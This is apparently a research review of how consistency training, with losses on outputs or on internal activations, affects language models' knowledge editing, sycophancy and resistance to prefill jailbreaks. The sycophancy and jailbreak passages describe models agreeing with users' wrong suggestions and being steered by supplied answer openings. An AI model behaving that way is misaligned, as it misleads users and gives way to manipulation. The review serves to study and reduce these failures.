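Knowledge editing changes a specific fact a model has learned, for example by fine-tuning it on a replacement. If the model answers from a shared representation, its answers to related questions should change as well. In experiments with fictitious changes, Akyürek and colleagues found that these related answers rarely changed after ordinary fine-tuning.

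Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a network on a single example and measured how its outputs on other inputs changed. They argue that this influence should ideally respect logical consistency, carry through chains of causes, and weaken for inputs with less similar meanings. Both simple image networks and a modern language model violated these requirements.

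Deductive closure training did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the fictitious changes, but it also trains on many of the new facts' consequences, so this doesn't show that learning the facts alone changes how the model represents those consequences. A test of internal consistency needs consequences that don't appear in the training text. The reversed parent–child questions meet this condition, and the low scores on them after ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that a language model can store a fact in one form without being able to use it in others.

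None of these experiments began with a model trained for logical consistency. A more informative test would teach the same new fact to a consistency-trained model and to a copy without that training, then compare their answers about what the fact implies. If consistency training had created shared representations, the consistency-trained model should give more of the implied answers without having been trained on them.

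### Losses placed on outputs and on activations

Researchers can also apply the consistency loss to the activations themselves. The usual setting has two versions of a prompt: a clean one and a "wrapped" one with a misleading addition, such as a user's suggestion that a wrong answer is right. Activation consistency training compares the activations at every layer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* gives the loss as

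L = (α / K) × Σ MSE(h_clean, h_wrapped) (over all K layers)

Here h_clean and h_wrapped are a layer's activations for the clean and wrapped prompts, MSE is the average squared difference between them, and α is 0.0001, which keeps the numbers manageable. The gradient changes only the response to the wrapped prompt, so the clean activations serve as a target.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) explains why the loss covers all layers. Before training, the researchers copied activations from the clean prompt into the model while it processed the wrapped prompt. When they copied only layer 20, the model avoided sycophancy just 65% of the time. Training on every token made the model behave erratically, so they compared activations only over the final stretch of text that both prompts share.

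*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares four places to apply the loss. An output loss trains the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it answers the clean one. The other three losses compare internal quantities: the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), the attention weights that determine which tokens the model draws information from, and the activations inside the blocks that process each token separately.

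No location for the loss was best for every problem. Applying it to attention weights reduced sycophancy on one measure from 1.00 in the untrained model to 0.019. The output loss did better when the problem concerned a whole response. It nearly eliminated signs of distress after repeated rejection, whereas all three internal losses made them more frequent than in the untrained model.

The output loss also completely stopped attacks that supply the first words of the model's answer. The internal losses gave almost no training signal against these attacks, because the supplied words come after the prompt and a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. The prompt's activations are therefore the same with or without the supplied words.

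Gautam and colleagues gave 300 sycophancy prompts to Gemma-3-4B and to four versions of it, each trained with a different loss, and computed the average shift in activations that each loss caused. The three internal losses produced similar shifts, and training with one of them also lowered the other two. The output loss produced an unrelated shift, which pointed partly in the opposite direction in deeper layers. Training with it lowered the internal losses much less.

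However, the output loss also acted before the last layers. When Gautam and colleagues blocked the shift at any one middle layer, its effect on the answers almost disappeared for all four losses. This is evidence against a purely late correction, but perhaps weaker than it seems, because the residual stream carries everything that one layer passes to the next. Blocking the shift anywhere after its starting point should therefore remove most of its effect.

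On these prompts, training on outputs changed the middle layers without making the activations for clean and wrapped prompts much more alike. Neither of the two arguments predicts this combination. Gautam and colleagues' analysis covers sycophancy in one small model, and they caution that it doesn't establish a complete causal mechanism.

A loss on activations doesn't guarantee broader or better behaviour either. Training on sycophancy with one of the internal losses worsened distress after rejection, and activation consistency training can make an already sycophantic model more sycophantic (see the section on shortcuts).

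A loss on internal representations is also harder to apply to logical constraints than to paraphrases. Paraphrases can share the same target activations, but the activations for "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" should differ in some respects and agree in others. One could train a probe to read a truth value from each and apply the semantic loss to those values. The network might then learn to make the probe's readings consistent without changing the information it uses to answer.

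### Evidence from other kinds of training

Three further studies examine what training changes inside a model or in its stated choices. None uses a loss for logical constraints, so their evidence is only indirect.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* trained Qwen-2.5-14B on the guessing game, with ten numbers to choose from. After each turn, the researchers asked a copy of the model a side question: which number had it picked? A KL loss penalised later answers for differing from the first, and a cross-entropy loss trained the model on the answers to the side questions.

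| Training | Turns on which the choice changed | Dialogues with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| KL | 14.0% | 100% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% |

The KL loss made the stated choice more stable without reducing contradictions in the dialogue, while cross-entropy did roughly the reverse. Consistency in one kind of answer evidently need not extend to another. The right-hand column calls for some caution because the paper defines this measure as the share of dialogues without a violation but treats lower values as better. The percentages also fit a sample of only 21 dialogues.

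In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to arithmetic problems. At each stage, they inserted mistakes into worked solutions and trained probes on the model's activations to detect them. The model's accuracy on the problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes' scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend.

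The same kind of probe could distinguish early from late stages of training with a score of 0.93 at the final answer token, but hardly at all during the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of errors. However, the final token is the last position in the text, not the last layers of the network. Accuracy also rose by only about three points, so there may have been little internal change to find.

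*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares a model's layers before and after ordinary fine-tuning, without a consistency loss. One of its four tasks is MultiNLI, which Li and colleagues also used for their consistency losses. The raw activations before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The features that a sparse autoencoder found in these activations changed much more, especially in deeper layers. After 800 steps on MultiNLI, their similarity was 0.90 at layers 7 and 13 but 0.68 at layer 22.

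This pattern fits a late correction, but small changes in early layers could also produce it, because each layer builds on the previous ones and the changes can add up to a large difference in later layers. Freezing some layers, as in the medical study, gives clearer evidence about where a change occurred.

### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to have probed the same model before and after training with a logical consistency loss. The LLaMa-2 7b model that Calanzone and colleagues trained would be a good subject for such a study. Their combined constraint made its answers far more consistent under negation, and Bao and colleagues found that truth probes on the model before this training failed under negation for all six topics.

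A study could test whether internal representations become consistent by training a probe on plain statements at each layer, then checking its predictions on the negated versions, using entities left out of the consistency training. If the probes began to satisfy the negation constraint from the middle layers onwards, the loss would have changed more than the model's final step. If only the last layers and the answers became consistent, that would favour a late correction. The study would also need a copy of the model fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy on the same facts, including the derived and negated ones. Otherwise the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the consistency loss from that of the additional labels.
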